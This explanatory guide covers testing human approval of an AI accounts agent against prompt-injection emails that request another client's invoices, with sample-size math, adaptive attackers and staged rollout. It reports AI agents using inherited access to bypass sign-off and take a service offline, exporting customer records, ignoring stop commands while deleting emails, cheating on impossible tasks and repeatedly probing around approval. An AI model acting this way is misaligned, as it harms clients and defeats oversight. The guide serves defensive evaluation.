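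Comparing incident counts doesn't make up for missing denominators. In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and gives a separate tally of over 80. Bouke counts 22 incidents over a longer period that ended in September. These totals use different rules for what counts as one incident, and none includes the number of runs in which an incident could have happened.

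Even when studies report denominators, their rates may not be comparable. Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations and found 17 different units for an attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of clock time. Of those evaluations, 79 did not distinguish an agent that ran out of attempts from one that failed. Averaging rates from such studies would produce a number with no clear meaning.

### What approval needs in the team's office

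The next step is to list the support factors for approval and check each one. Wang and colleagues describe four ways an approval step fails: the agent skips it, it doesn't cover the operation that matters, the agent inherits a person's right to approve, or the person approves everything out of habit.

One example of an inherited right comes from Amazon. Kiro, a coding agent, received an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned a bug to fix. It could therefore bypass the two-person sign-off for production changes, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In another example, a financial company's agent exported 45,000 customer records after a request worded as routine administration. The company had no approval step for that operation.

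| Approval works only if | Owner's office | Team's office | Quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| It covers every way out | Emails need approval, meeting invitations don't | The agent can also send links to files | List every tool that can reach an outsider |
| The agent can't approve its own work | The owner approves from her own account | The agent uses an account with approval rights | Try to approve a draft from the agent's account |
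| The reader knows what is confidential | She knows all her suppliers | Members don't know one another's clients | Show members drafts about a colleague's client |
| The reader has time | 20 drafts a day | 100 drafts a day, more at the end of the month | Time ten approvals on a busy day |
| A rejection stops the email | The software holds each draft | Nobody has tried | Reject a harmless draft and look in the mail server's log |

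Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, in which a reviewer can record a rejection while the action remains possible. The last check matters because the two can look the same on screen.

The table also shows where the original claim assumes a single owner, who was protecting her own secrets, whereas the team's members would be protecting one another's clients. The team could use the transport formula to adjust for its heavier workload if the owner had counted the confidential drafts she caught on busy and quiet days separately, but she recorded only the total.

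Approval may also depend on a written instruction to the agent rather than on software. The instruction only works while it is in the agent's context, and long conversations are often summarised to save space. Bouke cites a study in which agents exceeded their limits in 87% of runs when a summary left those limits out.

By now the team knows that the approval step, as the owner set it up, would fail because the team's agent could approve its own emails and send out files without asking anyone. The team should fix both problems before running any experiment.

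### Guidance that states its own scope

Official guidance needs the same check, and some of it makes this easy by stating whom it is for. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with advanced AI agents, which the agencies call super intelligence (SI) agents. The agencies write that the practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but "may also apply to deployers".

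The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. They count an action as instructed if an attacker prompted it, so it is not a control incident if the accounts agent sends invoices to a stranger because the stranger's email told it to. Attaching the invoices unprompted to try to speed up a payment could count as one. The team has to prevent both, so it can see from the definitions alone that it needs other guidance on planted instructions.

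The TechRadar piece calls this exclusion a blind spot. It also objects that the practices recommend monitoring the model, its surrounding software, the computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens a deployed agent uses to act. Its author helps run a security company and may gain from such warnings, but anyone can check the omission. The exclusion probably does less harm than the piece implies, because NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend giving agents only the access they need and restricting their network connections. These measures limit the damage an agent can do regardless of who gave the instruction.

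Readers can still overlook the stated scope. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether companies designed and deployed AI reasonably, although the agencies don't offer them as legal guidance. A court or insurer that used them this way would be applying advice for AI laboratories to an accounts office, and nobody has tested whether that advice transfers.

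Guidance for deployers is still at an early stage. In a March report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, NIST (2026) noted repeated calls for guidance on methods. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

### Attacking the agent with approval on and off

The team next sets up a copy of its agent with invented clients and a mail server that delivers nothing. One member writes an email in which a supplier asks for another client's invoices. The team sends it many times with approval off and many times with it on, and counts how often the invoices are sent in each setting.

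The check has to start with approval off, to see whether the threat exists in this system. One failed attempt is weak evidence that it doesn't. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the NIST workshop found AI incidents hard to reproduce because a system can produce different outputs under similar conditions. If the attack never works in 30 independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, and the team would have no baseline for measuring the effect of approval.

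With approval on, real members should read the drafts during an ordinary working day, without knowing which come from attacks. They would read too carefully if every draft were suspicious, so the attacks should be mixed with harmless drafts. The test also needs enough attacks to measure the detection rate reliably. In Jarmak's example about automatic graders, a random sample of 100 items contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

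The number of runs depends on what the team wants to know. Suppose the attack succeeds 40% of the time without approval and 10% with it. The usual formula for the number of runs in each arm of the comparison is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning the test would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. With p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.1, the formula gives 29 runs per arm. Another common version gives 32, and a correction for small samples raises this to 38, so about 30 is the minimum.

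Thirty runs can show that approval helps, but not that the office is safe. A typical result would be 12 successful attacks without approval and three with it. Three out of 30 is compatible with a true attack success rate anywhere from 2% to 27%.

The team needs many more runs to show that failures are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 independent runs without a failure.

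| What the team wants to show | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Attack success falls from 40% to 10% | About 30 per arm |
| Attack success falls from 10% to 5% | About 430 per arm |
| Failure rate is below 1%, with no failures seen | 299 |
| Failure rate is below 1%, with one failure seen | 473 |

All of these figures assume independent runs, and using separate computers doesn't guarantee that. Bouke points out that runs can be related because they share a model, a task or an environment. Suppose the team reaches 299 runs by sending 23 different emails 13 times each. The repeats add less evidence than new wordings would, so the effective number of runs is roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of copies of each email and ρ is the correlation between the copies' results. With ρ = 0.5, the 299 runs count as about 43 independent runs, and the upper bound rises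 from 1% to about 7%.

### Attackers who adapt

Even 299 independent trials measure only how approval performs against the attacks in the test. An attacker looks for an email that works, not a typical one. Suppose that one wording in 1,000 always gets past the reader. A test with 299 random wordings has a 74% chance of missing it. An attacker who finds it can keep using it, and the failure rate against that attacker is then 100%.

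The comparison between 40% and 10% has the same weakness, because the team sends the same email in both arms. A real attacker who finds that members read the drafts might instead ask for a link to the file, or for the invoice totals in the body of a reply. The new email could succeed as often as the old one did before the team added approval, even if the experiment correctly measured how approval affected the old one.

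Attackers can also keep trying, as a customer's agent might with refund requests. If each email has a 1% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 299 independent attempts will succeed. The team used the same calculation to set its sample size.

The agent itself may be the one that adapts. NIST, NSA and CISA advise designing controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. Bouke's model shows how the risk builds up when an agent keeps trying. Suppose that on each attempt it has a constant chance e of exceeding its scope and a constant chance h of ending the run in any way, including by stopping safely. The chance that it exceeds its scope within K attempts is:

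F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

Suppose the team's agent can't finish a task within its limits. Each attempt has a 1% chance of finding a way around approval and a 4% chance of ending with the agent giving up, so the chance that an attempt ends the task, h, is 5%. With unlimited attempts, the agent will get around approval in 20% of such tasks. A limit of ten attempts lowers this to 8%. These chances may change as the agent learns from each refusal, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it is a good reason to limit retries and give the agent an easy way to ask for help. Bouke cites a benchmark on which GPT-5's rate of cheating on impossible tasks fell from 54% to 9% when it could refer the task to a person.

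The team should therefore also ask someone who knows exactly how its approval step works to spend a day trying to defeat it, changing tactics after every failure. The useful results are which routes worked and how many attempts they took; a percentage would mean little. If none worked, the team knows only that this person could not defeat the step in a day.

### Introducing the agent in stages

Once the agent has passed these tests, the team can let it email only colleagues at first, then existing clients, and finally strangers. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority gradually like this within a defined class of action, without counting evidence from one class toward another. For example, a thousand emails sent to colleagues without a problem don't show how the agent will respond to an outsider who asks for invoices.

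The team needs to write down a stopping rule before each stage. For example, it might pause the agent after any confirmed leak, or after members reject three confidential drafts in a week. The second condition lets the team catch problems before they harm a client.

After a leak, the team should restart its count of clean emails only if it has changed something that caused the leak, and it should record every restart. Restarting after every leak and moving to the next stage after 299 clean emails in a row would be far too lenient, because an agent that leaks in 1% of emails will eventually have such a run by luck, on average after about 1,900 emails, or 19 working days for this team.

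A team should also make sure that it can stop the agent. Wang and colleagues describe a user whose OpenClaw agent began deleting her inbox and ignored repeated commands to stop that she sent from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, the agent had deleted more than 200 emails. The agent may also need a way to stop itself. During one of Anthropic's tests, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration prevented it, and it tried to give up seven more times.

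According to the National Law Review's summary, the federal practices call for checking that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work before the team restarts after a pause. They also call for checking that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. Passing a replay is only a minimum, and someone should also record the remaining risk and who accepted it.

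Logs have to last long enough for someone to discover the leak. According to the TechRadar piece, companies typically keep logs for 90 days. It gives three delays from 2026: 72 days before Anthropic found the false police tip, 84 days before OpenAI notified Australia of a breach, and about four months before Google confirmed one. Only the last exceeds 90 days, but the other two would have left investigators 18 and six days to save the evidence.

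### Publishing the failures

If the team publishes only its success, the next reader will face the same problem the team faced at the start. A useful report would give the number of attacks with approval on and off, how many got through, who read the drafts, which model the agent used, and every pause. It would also describe the changes the team made before testing, because they are part of the final control.

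For each leak, the team can record the items on Bouke's minimum list for incident reports: whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits, whether it had a way to stop or ask for help and used it, what allowed the action to succeed, how many agents took part and how they communicated, and when the event happened, was discovered and was disclosed. Most of this takes a few minutes to record at the time but may be impossible to reconstruct a year later.

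Near misses belong in the report too. The six drafts that the original owner rejected were the most informative events of her four months, and she could have shared them with the confidential details removed. Deployers are often the only people who can publish such cases because, as TechRadar's contributor notes, a model's developer can see what an agent tried to do, but only the company using it can see what happened in its own systems.

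### What a small team should check first

A six-person accounting team can find the worst problems even if it can't run 299 trials. Rewriting the claim and filling in the table of support factors takes an afternoon, and in this example doing so showed that the agent could approve its own emails. Rejecting a harmless draft and testing the off switch takes a few more minutes.

The team should next plant a few confidential drafts among its ordinary ones. If members miss 40% of confidential drafts, a test with five independent drafts has a 92% chance of exposing the problem. If they miss 10%, the chance is only 41%. A small test can therefore reveal a bad control, but passing it doesn't show that the control is good.

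Restricting what the agent can do often takes less work than measuring how it behaves. Jarmak has a section headed "Engineering controls can precede prevalence evidence", and the accounts team can apply the same idea. If the agent can open only the folder of the client it is writing to, it can't attach another client's invoices, whatever the email says and however tired the reader is. The team could set up that restriction in perhaps an hour and test it with one attempted file access. The team can then save its longer experiments for information the agent needs to do its job.
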